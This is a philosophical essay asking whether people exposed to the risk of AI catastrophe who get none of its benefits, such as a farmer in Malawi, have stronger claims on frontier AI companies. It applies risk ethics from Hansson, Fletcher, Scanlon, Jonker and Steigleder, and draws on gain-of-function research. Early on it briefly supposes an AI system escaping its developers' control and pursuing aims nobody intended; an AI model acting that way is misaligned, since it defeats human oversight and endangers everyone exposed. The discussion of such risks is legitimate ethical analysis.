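# People exposed to AI catastrophe who receive none of its benefits

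## Who the exposed are and what they could claim

A farmer in rural Malawi grows maize, has no internet connection and has never used an artificial intelligence (AI) model. An accountant in Toronto pays for a monthly subscription to one, which speeds up the day's paperwork. A retired engineer in California owns shares in the company that built that model. If an AI model ever caused a very large number of deaths, all three could be among the dead, but only the accountant and the engineer would have benefited from the company beforehand. Whether this gives the farmer a stronger claim on the company than the accountant has is a question in the ethics of risk, the branch of moral philosophy about when one person may endanger another. Philosophers developed many of its ideas while thinking about railways, dams and nuclear plants.

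Frontier AI companies are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable general AI models. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, images and computer code, and can then write, program, give advice and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An AI catastrophe is a very large loss of life, or a lasting collapse of society, caused by AI. Someone might misuse a model to design a biological weapon, a company might lose control of a system that pursues aims nobody intended, or AI might worsen a conflict between states. The worst case is human extinction.

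Thresholds for catastrophe vary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds and counted an event as catastrophic if it caused either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The farmer's question concerns the deadlier end of that scale. It does not depend on a particular estimate of the likelihood, as long as the chance is large enough to matter to the person exposed to it.

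### Three roles

Almost any decision about a risk involves people who may be hurt, people who gain and people who decide. In 2007 the Swedish philosophers Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson made these roles (the risk-exposed, the beneficiary and the decision-maker) the basis of a three-party model. One person can hold two of them, or all three. The model comes with seven questions, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply to a new type of nuclear plant. In plain words they are:

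1. How much do the people who run the risk gain from it?
2. Is the split of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
4. How far do the people who run the risk decide on it themselves?
5. Can they get all the information that bears on it?
6. Is it impossible to inform or include some of them?
7. Does the decision-maker gain from the danger to others?

Almost every answer to Hermansson and Hansson's seven questions is bad for the farmer, who gains nothing, decides nothing and has little means of learning that the risk exists. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand read the sixth question as covering future generations, who cannot be consulted, and in practice a person with no internet connection and no reason to have heard of frontier AI is not much easier to reach. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand treat the seventh as a test of trust, since the public may stop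 believing officials or firms that profit from other people's exposure. All seven can be answered without estimating the probability of catastrophe. Hermansson and Hansson leave analysts to judge what a fair split of risks and benefits would be by whichever moral theory they hold, and regard the questions as open to amendment.

Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) turns the model into a procedure. The analyst sorts everyone concerned into the three roles, looks for ethically troubling combinations of roles, and then considers whether the benefit outweighs the risk for each individual, how risks and benefits are distributed across people, whose rights are at stake, and who holds power. Hansson intends this to supplement the usual calculation of probabilities and severities.

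| | May be hurt | Gains | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer without access | yes | no | no |
| Subscriber | yes | yes | no, apart from the choice to stop paying |
| Shareholder | yes | yes | slightly, by voting |
| Company executives | yes | yes, greatly | yes |
| Government of the company's home country | yes, through its citizens | yes | partly, by regulating |
| Government of a country with no AI industry | yes, through its citizens | little so far | hardly |

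In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) applied Hansson's procedure to add-on networks that make blockchain payments cheaper. They single out two combinations as ethically problematic. In the first, people decide and benefit without a matching share of the exposure, which encourages risk-taking. In the second, people are exposed but neither benefit nor decide.

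Frontier AI fits the first of these descriptions only loosely, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the executives too, which gives them a reason for caution that the operator of a payment network lacks. But the executives could also gain a fortune and a place in history, and the farmer could not, so they could reasonably disagree about whether the same odds are acceptable. The farmer has the worst combination in the table, with no benefit to offset the risk and no influence over it.

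The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw a similar gap. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and held the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and other rule-setting bodies, most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, in which whoever controls a risk does not bear its full consequences. These findings are expert opinion, not a measurement of harm. They also group users with the wider public, so they support a complaint that the farmer and the accountant share against the company but do little to show which of them has the better one.

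Of the 129 blockchain projects that Ishmaev and colleagues examined, 86 percent allowed operators to change the underlying code at once, with no period in which users could first withdraw their money. Ishmaev and colleagues liken this to imposing a risk without consent. Still, people can avoid that risk by never putting money into such a network. The accountant has no similar way to avoid the danger from frontier AI. Cancelling the subscription would end the benefit but not the danger, so paying for the product can hardly count as agreeing to the risk of catastrophe.

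### Who receives none of the benefits

The farmer is a clear case of an exposed non-beneficiary, someone whom AI may hurt, who gains nothing from it on balance, and who has no part in decisions about it. Several other groups seem similar, but some of them do not fit this definition.

People without access to AI belong to this group unless its benefits reach them some other way. They may lack electricity, an internet connection, a device, money, or a model that works in their language.

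People barred from the products by law or company policy are harder to classify. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in mainland China, but a student in Beijing can use a capable Chinese model instead. The student benefits from AI in general but, like the farmer, is exposed to whatever OpenAI builds and shut out of what it sells. The definition above counts benefits from AI as a whole, so it excludes the student but includes anyone who is barred and has no substitute. There is also a case for counting benefits from each company separately, since the question is what people can claim from particular companies. A company that chose to exclude people has less excuse than it has with the farmer, because it both imposes the danger on them and withholds the product.

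Some people could use AI but refuse to, for example for religious reasons or because they think the technology is too dangerous to support. They gain nothing directly but still bear the risk. A company can tell them, though not the farmer, that they were offered the benefit. That reply has some force against a demand for a share of the gains, but very little against a demand for safety, since declining a benefit doesn't mean agreeing to be endangered. Refusers therefore belong in this group, but they have fewer claims.

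Some people use AI and are worse off because of it. A translator may use a model every day and earn half as much as before because clients now do the easy work with the same model. The translator belongs in this group if the losses outweigh the gains, but it is hard to decide which losses to count. Ishmaev and colleagues discuss users who save a little on one small payment while risking a large sum, and conclude that such people are effectively in the same position as those who are only exposed to the risk. On that reasoning, the chance of catastrophe itself counts as a loss, and even an accountant who otherwise gains from AI might be a net loser if the chance is high enough. Membership in the group would then change with every new forecast. It is clearer to leave the danger out when deciding who gains from AI, and to ask separately whether the gain is enough to justify the danger.

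Indirect gains are the hardest to deal with, because nearly everyone may have some. A clinic in the farmer's district might one day stock a drug that researchers found with AI. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a template for making the ethical case for an AI system, takes up Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits", but it counts foreseeable benefits as well as those that have already arrived. Under either standard, a farmer whose child has taken the drug has gained, and may no longer belong to the group if the gain is big enough. Under Hansson's rule, a farmer still belongs to it if a company has only promised cheap medicine. Much of the later disagreement is about how good a forecast has to be before it counts as a benefit.

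### The farmer as a stakeholder

Business ethicists use the word "stakeholder" for people who have a claim on a company without owning it. In 1984 the American philosopher R. Edward Freeman defined the term broadly as anyone who can affect a firm's pursuit of its goals or is affected by it. This definition covers so many people that it gives managers little guidance. In 1994 the Canadian management scholar Max Clarkson narrowed it by tying the stake to risk. In his account, voluntary stakeholders have put something of value into the firm, such as money or labour, and could lose it. Involuntary stakeholders are put at risk by the firm's activities without having chosen to deal with it. *ECHO* (2025), a paper on how to anticipate harm from AI, uses a similar term, "passive stakeholders", for people whom a system may substantially affect although they play no part in building or running it.

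The farmer is an involuntary stakeholder in every frontier AI company, while the accountant has chosen to deal with one of them. But the accountant would be just as exposed to catastrophe without the subscription. Clarkson's idea therefore explains why the farmer has a claim at all, though it does not by itself make that claim stronger than the accountant's. If the farmer's claim is stronger, it must be because the farmer receives none of the benefits.

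### What "stronger" could mean

A claim can be stronger than another in three ways, and an argument for one of them need not support the others.

The farmer might have a claim even if the accountant has none. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, presents Hansson's view that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. A flat ban on endangering others would bring ordinary life to a halt, since anyone who drives down a street puts its residents at some risk. The right therefore gives way when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the particular person exposed. Driving can meet this condition because the residents also drive or have things delivered. By the same test, the company's act would wrong the farmer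 but might not wrong the accountant. The accountant's subscription doesn't settle the matter, though, because the system must also be equitable, and faster paperwork may be too little benefit to justify even a small chance of death.

Alternatively, both have claims, but the farmer's carries more weight when the two conflict. Suppose a company learns of a danger and can help only some places prepare. Giving the farmer's claim more weight means helping Malawi before Toronto even if people in both places are in equal danger. If the farmer were in more danger, that alone would be a reason to help Malawi first, without any appeal to the lack of benefits. Poverty and lack of benefits usually occur together, so it is easy to attribute to one a claim that rests on the other. A rich recluse who refuses all AI would be a test case, because he receives no benefits but is not especially vulnerable.

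An accountant who benefits from AI and a farmer who does not may have equal claims to safety, but the AI company may owe the farmer something more. The accountant has already received a return for living with the risk of catastrophe, and the farmer could ask for one too.

### Protection, a share, a say

What the farmer might ask for also varies. The most obvious request is protection, meaning a smaller chance of catastrophe and less harm if one comes. The Clarkson Centre (2017), in principles for managers that date from 1999, gives two instructions that conflict here. Managers should minimise the harms and risks of corporate activity and compensate people for those they cannot avoid, which allows a company to continue if it pays. They should also avoid altogether any activity whose risks would be "patently unacceptable" to stakeholders who clearly understood them, which would require the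 company to stop. It is not obvious that the first instruction applies at all to a risk that includes extinction.

The exposed could separately claim a share of the gains, or compensation. Another principle in the Sustainability Dictionary's *Clarkson Principles* (2006) is that managers should try to distribute the benefits and burdens of corporate activity fairly, taking into account each group's risks and vulnerabilities. Compensation for ordinary accidents follows the injury. After an extinction there would be nobody to pay or be paid, and after a lesser catastrophe the company might not survive to meet its debts. Any payment worth having would therefore need to come beforehand, for bearing the risk. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand report the worry that paying people to accept a danger amounts to bribery, and mention payment in kind, or in social benefits, as the alternative.

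The farmer could also ask for a say in decisions about the risk. Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, argues that when firms do business in poor countries, the people whom a risky decision may harm should take part in making it, because people reasonably differ in how they feel about risk. Jonker imagines someone breaking into a neighbour's house to save a third person from choking. The rescuer can kick the door down or blow it open with explosives, which is easier but carries a small chance of burning the house down. Even if the average loss to the owner is the same either way, the owner may care far more about the chance of losing the house than about a broken door, and the rescuer cannot show that this is a mistake by calculating average losses.

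Jonker argues that guessing at other people's attitudes is a poor substitute for asking them, partly because of incentives. The stronger party has reason to be bolder than the people it exposes, and those people have reason to sound bolder than they are. For cases where participation is impractical, Jonker proposes a fallback, the Vulnerability Veto, which requires decision-makers to be risk-averse about losses to the most vulnerable. A frontier AI company exposes some eight billion people and could consult only a tiny fraction of them, so the fallback would probably matter more to the farmer than the right to take part. The rich recluse could not invoke it, because it depends on vulnerability rather than lack of benefit.

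## The view that danger without benefit is unfair in itself

People who hold the unfairness view think that endangering the farmer while giving nothing in return is a wrong on top of the danger itself. Philosophers came to this idea partly through a problem about rights.

### Why a right against every risk fails

Almost everyone agrees that killing the farmer would violate the farmer's rights. But if creating a chance of the farmer's death violates them too, then driving down a street and heating a house with coal also violate people's rights, because both create some chance of killing someone. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

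One proposed solution is to ignore risks below a certain probability. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reports that the most common proposals for deadly risks set the limit at one in 100,000 or one in a million. Drawing on the American philosopher Robert Nozick, he doubts that a believer in rights could defend any such limit. Stealing a pin violates its owner's rights, so rights have no lower limit for the size of a harm, and it is hard to see why they would have one for its probability.

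Another proposal lets people infringe the right as long as they pay compensation. The philosopher Sune Holm examines both proposals in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* and finds serious practical problems in each. Holm concludes that the problem of paralysis seems fatal to the right unless there is a good account of how large a risk must be before it counts. Requiring permission from everyone affected does not help either, because the driver's neighbour could veto the driving and the driver could veto the neighbour's coal fire.

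Professional risk analysts avoid paralysis by accepting a risk if its total benefits outweigh its total harms, weighted by probability, whoever receives them. Hansson objects that this treats people as interchangeable. A polluting factory in Sweden might earn the country enough to outweigh the harm its fumes do to people's health, while the people who live beside it breathe all the fumes and see little of the money. In another example, gas is leaking in a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who would each have a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. The repair would cause 0.9 deaths on average and the release ten, so the analyst would send in the repairman. Hansson claims only that a manager could refuse without being irrational, to avoid treating one person unfairly. Ten expected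 deaths is a lot to accept for that reason.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own answer is that the exposure must be part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He reaches this condition by proposing a simpler rule, finding a counterexample, and revising the rule.

Hansson allows people to exchange risks, as drivers do when they put up with each other's cars, because a stricter rule would forbid too much. If a risk were acceptable only when it brought a greater benefit to the person exposed to it, the farmer would be completely protected, but road traffic would have to end, since a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive to work.

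That rule still covers only trades of like for like. Two factories, far apart, might each slightly endanger their neighbours while making something those neighbours never buy but the other factory's neighbours use. Both groups then gain from an arrangement under which both factories run. Hansson therefore widens the rule to cover any social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

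In the last case, a society has two classes, and the lower class does all the dangerous work but lives only slightly better than it would outside society. The system still works to the lower class's advantage, but Hansson thinks that people who bear risks can also demand a fair share of the advantages, so he adds the requirement that the system be equitable. He calls the result a preliminary proposal. Someone who follows it has to show why this particular person should be exposed to a risk, whereas an analyst has to show that the risk is worth taking.

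Frontier AI seems to fail this test in the farmer's case. An AI company could reply that Hansson speaks of a system, and that the system here is modern technology as a whole, of which frontier AI is one part. The farmer may plant improved maize and may have been vaccinated as a child, and both benefits came from societies that allow risky research.

This reply is too permissive, because it would excuse any new danger, however large, provided that earlier inventions had done enough good. It also ignores the exchange of risks in the factory example, where each group of neighbours uses a product that endangers the other. The farmer uses nothing that endangers anybody in California. Even if the reply worked, the wider system would still have to be equitable. Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* raises a doubt about that, because some people exposed to the risks of science gain much more from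 it than others do.

Selgelid also thinks that Hansson's condition is too strict if it is absolute. Some unfairness may be inevitable in the world economy, and a small amount might be worth accepting for a very large gain. He proposes instead that exposing people to a risk becomes more acceptable the fairer the system is and the more it works to their advantage. On this version, the farmer's complaint still counts against the company but is not enough on its own to rule out imposing the risk.

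### Risks that run in one direction

The idea of exchange also has a history in tort law, the law under which injured people sue those who injured them. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argued against deciding such cases by their effect on the community's welfare. Under that approach, which he called the paradigm of reasonableness, victims have to absorb their losses whenever the activity that hurt them does more good than harm. He thought that courts had often followed a different principle, the paradigm of reciprocity, under which victims can recover damages if the risk that injured them was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they imposed on the defendant.

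Two planes flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so after a collision neither owner can recover damages unless the other side was careless. But a pilot endangers people on the ground who do not endanger the pilot, so if the plane crashes on a house, the plane's owner has to pay even if nobody made a mistake. Likewise, owners are liable for damage by wild animals without any proof of carelessness, but not for damage by ordinary pets, because most households have pets, children or friends who pose some small risk to the neighbours. Fletcher applied the same principle to an English case in which water from a new reservoir broke through an abandoned mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir's owner lost, even though the contractors had been the careless ones. Fletcher suggests that the result would have been different in textile country, where everybody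 had dams and reservoirs.

Frontier AI companies impose a risk on maize farmers, who impose none in return. On Fletcher's principle, a company would owe a farmer for any injury it caused, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution and building the model had been a good bet for humanity. But the accountant in Toronto, who benefits from AI, doesn't endanger the company either. Fletcher considers the risks a victim creates, not the benefits the victim receives. A homeowner under a flight path who flies every month has the same claim as a neighbour who has never flown. Fletcher's theory therefore gives the farmer a claim, but not a stronger one than the accountant's.

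Slavny (2024), a critic of Fletcher, gives the farmer a stronger case in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*. He finds no compelling moral reason to care whether a risk runs in only one direction. He argues that it matters more how far either party could have avoided the risk and who received the benefits of the risky activity. Neither the farmer nor the accountant could have avoided a catastrophe, so only the second factor distinguishes them. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, similarly holds that fairness in accident law is mainly about how people share the burdens and benefits of risky activities.

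All three, however, write about who should pay after an accident. Fletcher says that in many of his cases the activity was reasonable and no court would have forbidden it. His argument therefore supports compensating the farmer much better than it supports stopping the company, but the farmer could hardly collect compensation after a catastrophe.

### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualism is a moral theory on which an act is right only if the person doing it could justify it to everyone it affects. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the theory its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he proposed that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) explains two conditions on this test. First, only individuals can object, each on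 their own behalf, so small complaints from many people cannot be added together. Second, a person cannot reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more heavily.

Contractualists usually object to harming a few people badly for the modest benefit of many. Suppose that killing a man called Bob would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Someone who adds up harms and benefits might think that killing him would be justified if it spared enough people. For a contractualist the number makes no difference, because Bob would lose his life and none of the others would lose anything comparable.

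Risk complicates the argument because, before the event, nobody has lost anything. Contractualists disagree about whether to assess people's complaints before or after the harm occurs, and they debate the question using a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford in which debris from planes seriously injures a few people on the ground. Endörfer supposes that ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of injury over a lifetime.

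Ex ante contractualists, including Aaron James (2012), judge the matter beforehand, when each person on the ground faces only a tiny chance of injury. That chance weighs less than a passenger's certain loss if nobody may fly, so air travel is permissible. Ex post contractualists look at how things can be expected to turn out. With those numbers, about ten people will be injured, and although nobody can name them yet, any of them could say that losing an arm is worse than missing a holiday, which would rule out air travel. James objects that under this approach a complaint about death will always outweigh lesser ones, which brings back the problem of paralysis.

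Endörfer thinks that compensation can rescue the ex post position. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses his left arm to falling debris. If $500,000 would fully make up for the injury, a scheme could pay Jeb that sum after the accident, or pay everybody under the flight path 50 cents in advance, which is $500,000 multiplied by the one-in-a-million chance of being injured. A person who did not know whom the debris would hit, and who cared only about averages, would have no reason to prefer either scheme. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb afterwards that the 50 cents settled the matter. In his view, air travel is justifiable to people like Jeb only if they receive close to full compensation when they are hurt.

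If we judge the risk beforehand, the farmer and the accountant can each complain about the chance of dying, but only the accountant has gains to set against it. The farmer's complaint is therefore stronger by the value of those gains, which may be small if they amount to an hour saved each week. Whether the farmer's complaint is strong enough to forbid frontier AI depends on how much a ban would harm the person who would lose most from it, who might be a patient waiting for a drug that AI would help to find. If we judge afterwards, the difference disappears, since a dead accountant has lost as much as a dead farmer and the earlier gains are little compensation.

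The two positions may be closer on AI catastrophe than on air travel. Endörfer limits the ex post argument to foreseeable harms, where it is almost certain that somebody will suffer. Falling debris qualifies because there are millions of separate small chances of harm. A catastrophe that kills everyone is a single event. If its probability were 2 percent, there would be a 98 percent chance that it killed nobody, even though the average toll would be about 160 million deaths. Endörfer grants that where no particular harm is foreseeable, even ex post contractualists may discount a complaint by its probability. They would then weigh the farmer's complaint much as James does, and the farmer's lack of benefits would matter again.

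Endörfer's argument about Jeb does not apply as well to AI catastrophe. A company could pay the farmer only in advance, and Endörfer finds advance payment callous when nothing follows it. Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to press for prevention, because money cannot help the victims of a catastrophe as it can help Jeb. But that reason applies to the accountant as well as the farmer.

### Where power lies

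Jonker's two constraints on business in poor countries, the right of those at risk to take part and the Vulnerability Veto, rest on a different inequality. When a factory owner decides whether to build one emergency exit or two, the decision matters far more to the workers than to the owner. Jonker calls this choice displacement, because control has moved away from the people with most at stake. He argues that being able to act on one's own attitude to risk is part of being the author of one's own life, so people who cannot decide for themselves still have an interest in a decision that reflects their attitude.

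Under the veto, if two options have the same average effect on well-being, a decision-maker must choose the one whose worst outcome for vulnerable people is less bad. An option whose worst outcome for them is more severe can still be chosen if its average effect is better. Jonker singles out the vulnerable because one bad shock can trap a poor household in poverty permanently, while a richer one recovers.

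A frontier AI company with two equally promising plans for releasing a model would therefore have to choose the one that is safer for people like the farmer. This argument doesn't depend on whether those people miss out on the benefits. In Jonker's example of a dam that floods traditional grazing land, the herders may gain a great deal and still have no control over the decision.

### Dangerous viruses and people who may never get the vaccine

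The closest precedent for the farmer's position is gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities. In 2012, two teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human flu. Defenders said such work would help scientists recognise dangerous natural strains early and prepare vaccines. Critics replied that natural strains might turn out differently, that monitoring was too weak to catch a dangerous one in time, and that manufacturers were unlikely to stock vaccines for a strain that had not yet appeared.

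Flu researchers voluntarily halted these experiments from January 2012 to February 2013. In 2014, after safety lapses with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the United States paused its funding for such experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

Estimates of the danger differed widely. Selgelid reports that Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance, per laboratory per year of work, of starting a pandemic that would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people. If that risk were spread evenly over the 7.3 billion people then alive, each person's chance of dying would be between about one in 36 million and one in 5,000 for every year that one such laboratory operated. Fouchier used the same data, allowed for his own safety measures, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years.

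A later assessment for the US government put the yearly chance of a global pandemic from an accident in American research at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* multiplies this by eight to allow for deliberate misuse and for research in other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent. At the top of that range, such a pandemic would be more likely than not within a century.

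A pandemic virus would reach both Malawi and the Netherlands, but vaccines are distributed less evenly. In 2021 Africa, with about a fifth of the world's population, received roughly 3 percent of all COVID-19 doses. Selgelid reports Nicholas Evans's argument that research produces benefits only where there are hospitals, disease monitoring, vaccine production and political will, all of which vary widely between countries. He also quotes the law professor Alta Charo, who expected the benefits to go disproportionately to wealthier people and countries. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the microbiologist David Relman said that an assessment should cover the worldwide distribution of risks and benefits, which he called a question of justice. *Boundaries for Biosecurity*, in Issues in Science and Technology,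 likewise complains that much of the benefit of modern virology as a whole never reaches the world's poor.

Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015) give a fuller argument in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*. They observe that research ethics has concentrated on the volunteers in experiments, while institutions have treated accidental infections largely as a matter of workplace health. A study that endangers one volunteer therefore faces ethical requirements that don't apply to a study that endangers millions of bystanders but uses no volunteers. They propose extending some of the protections to the public. They take two requirements from the Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up after trying Nazi doctors: an experiment should yield results for the good of society that no other method can provide, and its risks should be in proportion to its humanitarian benefit.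 Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had already applied the same standards to the flu experiments.

These requirements would rule out a good deal of dangerous research, but they concern the good of society as a whole. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* finds that the Nuremberg Code, unlike two later codes, contains no specific obligations of justice. A research programme could meet the Nuremberg requirements even if every useful result went to rich countries. Selgelid offers a further principle that covers the farmer's case. He argues that research is less acceptable if its risks fall on some people more than others, if they fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or if nobody compensates the victims. He wants rich countries that fund such work to reduce the risks for vulnerable people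 abroad as well as at home, make the benefits widely available and compensate those who are harmed. He also thinks that how far other countries accept the research should count.

*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024) treats the distribution of risk as an ethical topic in its own right, alongside assessing and managing risks.

The case gives the unfairness view some support, because people who worked on a real policy took missing benefits seriously, and Selgelid lists them separately from unequal risk. But the benefit that people in poor countries would miss is mostly a vaccine, and someone without one is more likely to die in the pandemic, so anyone who cares only about danger would object just as strongly. Missing out on faster paperwork, by contrast, leaves the farmer no more exposed to catastrophe than the accountant. Safety rules can also create unfairness. Some scientists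 resisted a demand that all such work take place in laboratories of the highest safety level, partly because it would shut less wealthy countries out of the research.

### Hard cases

An ambulance speeding to a patient puts pedestrians at risk, and most of them will never need an ambulance on that street. In the ordinary version of this case, Hansson's defenders can easily reply that nobody knows in advance who will need an ambulance, and that every resident benefits from living in a city that has them.

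The case is harder if one pedestrian's religion forbids hospital treatment. That person gains nothing from ambulances, yet few people would say that the driver wrongs the pedestrian by hurrying. Contractualists can explain this because the patient could die, while the pedestrian bears only a very small extra risk. Selgelid's softer principle also allows it, because a large enough gain can outweigh some unfairness. On both views, people may sometimes endanger someone who gets nothing in return. The purpose also matters, because a driver who took the same corners at the same speed to deliver pizzas could not justify the risk to the pedestrian. Whether an AI company can justify the risk to the farmer depends on whether the purpose of its models is closer in importance to saving a patient or to delivering a pizza.

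A critic could also use medical trials to argue that what looks like unfairness about benefits is really a worry about consent. If researchers test a vaccine by giving volunteers a weakened live virus, a volunteer might pass it on to a flatmate. The volunteer agreed to the risk and the flatmate did not, and this alone seems to explain why the flatmate has the stronger complaint. The volunteer may benefit no more than the flatmate, since most of the gains from a trial go to future patients.

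We can test this by keeping consent the same and changing only the benefit. Suppose two flatmates are equally exposed to the weakened virus, and the researchers asked neither for consent. One belongs to a group that often catches the disease and would be among the first to receive the vaccine. The other is immune to the disease but could still fall ill from the weakened virus. The researchers should have asked both, but they can tell only the first that the trial may help people in the same position. Some of the unfairness seems to remain apart from the lack of consent, though it looks like the smaller part of the complaint.

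People who could benefit but refuse are also a problem for this view. If refusing a benefit gave a person a veto, anybody could stop any risky project by turning down what it offered. If refusing cancelled every complaint, a company could offer everyone a free trial and then endanger the whole world, and nobody who had refused could complain. Endörfer's account of contractualism suggests a middle position. Contractualists consider the reasons that people in a certain position normally have, such as wanting to keep their limbs, rather than each person's actual wishes. Someone in good health who turns down a fair offer still has the normal reasons to want safety, and gives up only the complaint that nobody made them a fair offer.

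Jeb may well be a refuser, since an Amish farmer who stays off planes probably does so for religious reasons. Endörfer never suggests that this reduces what Jeb should receive for his arm.

### Which kind of stronger claim survives

The boldest of the three possible meanings of a stronger claim was that only the farmer has a claim. That requires the accountant's benefits to be large and fair enough to clear the company completely, and faster paperwork probably falls short. Fletcher would recognize both complaints, as would contractualists of either kind. The farmer's claim is exclusive only if AI turns out to be very good for the accountant or the danger is very small.

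The claim that the farmer's complaint carries more weight is more plausible, but within limits. It holds when the question is whether a company may impose the risk at all, because the farmer has no benefits to offset it. It is much less convincing when the company has to decide whom to protect. If a warning could reach only one person in time, it would be odd to send it to the rich recluse who refuses AI rather than to an equally endangered accountant just because the accountant had received some benefits.

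The most defensible part of this view is the claim to a further remedy. If the wrong is risking someone's life and giving nothing back, the company can correct it by giving something back or by removing the risk. Hansson's demand for a fair share suggests this, as do Slavny's and Keating's arguments about the benefits of risky activities. This claim also fits the hard cases. The pedestrian who rejects hospitals has too small a complaint to stop the ambulance, and the person who declines the offer keeps every claim to safety.

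A company could satisfy this claim without making anybody safer. Suppose it gave the farmer a phone, an internet connection and a model that worked well in Chichewa, and their harvests doubled. Most of the complaint about unfairness would be gone, but the farmer would be just as likely to die in a catastrophe.

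## The view that danger alone grounds the claim

People who hold the danger view think a person has a claim on an AI company because the company might kill them, regardless of what they get from AI. A farmer who has doubled a harvest by using a good model on a phone is in much the same position as the accountant in Toronto, since both gain from AI and both could die in a catastrophe. On the danger view, the farmer's claim to safety was just as strong before the phone arrived.

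Their simplest argument is that death would be as great a loss to the accountant as to the farmer, and the hours a subscription has saved are trivial by comparison. If the accountant has a three-year-old daughter, the daughter has gained from AI too, because her parent gets home earlier. But it would be grotesque to conclude that she has a weaker claim to grow up than a child in a village without internet access.

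Paying for the subscription did not mean the accountant agreed to the danger, either, since cancelling would not remove it. In *Risk and Rights* (2012), the German philosopher Steigleder holds that people can accept a serious risk only by explicit, informed and voluntary consent. He also doubts that accepting a danger under pressure is enough. A worker might sensibly prefer handling poisonous chemicals to being unemployed, but an employer who could easily make the work safer still has no right to expose the worker. An accountant who subscribes because every rival firm does faces a milder form of the same pressure. Even a subscriber who signed a clear statement accepting the risk of extinction could consent only for themselves.

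### The taxi at the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) describes a danger to people who would also benefit. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives. The drawbridge ahead is starting to open, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and you decline.

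Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5. He notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes are far larger, with eight billion lives at risk instead of four, and a useful product to gain instead of five minutes. The driver also at least asked. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver. This is least obvious for the stakes, because the gains are larger too, but he thinks the possible harm is still many orders of magnitude greater than the good.

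The passengers would arrive five minutes early, just as the driver would, so they aren't objecting to being left out of the benefit. A passenger who was in no hurry and had nothing to gain from the jump could add that complaint, but it would sound odd beside the one they all share. Häggström doesn't discuss how the benefits of AI are divided, so he is not arguing against the unfairness view. Still, his example suggests that when a risk is bad enough, people have a full complaint regardless of who gains.

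His historical precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". Their colleagues went ahead with the test. A shepherd in neutral Switzerland had much less to gain from the bomb than people in the Allied countries did, but it is hard to believe that the physicists therefore owed the shepherd a more careful calculation.

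### Permitting ordinary risks without counting benefits

Hansson brought benefits into the ethics of risk because a right against every danger would forbid driving. Anyone who leaves benefits out needs another explanation of why people may drive, and Steigleder offers one. He finds a fair exchange of risks unconvincing as a justification for driving because some pedestrians and cyclists never drive. In his view, people may drive because an attentive driver can control the danger well enough to be confident of hitting nobody, and because a general ban would restrict drivers too much. He also allows risks of minor harm, such as passing on a cold, and risks of damage that the person responsible could almost fully compensate for, such as spilling coffee on a borrowed book. This last exception does not cover risks of death, because nobody can compensate for death.

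Steigleder puts risks that could harm a great many people in a different category, even if they appear controllable. Imposing them is wrong by default, whoever gains. He recognises three possible justifications: the people affected might agree, the risk might be necessary in an emergency to protect someone's more important rights, or it might belong to a social practice that protects people from greater risks. An AI company would probably appeal to the third, arguing that AI will cure diseases or prevent wars. But Steigleder requires that every person exposed be better protected overall, and he rules out endangering some people only to make others safer or give them more opportunities.

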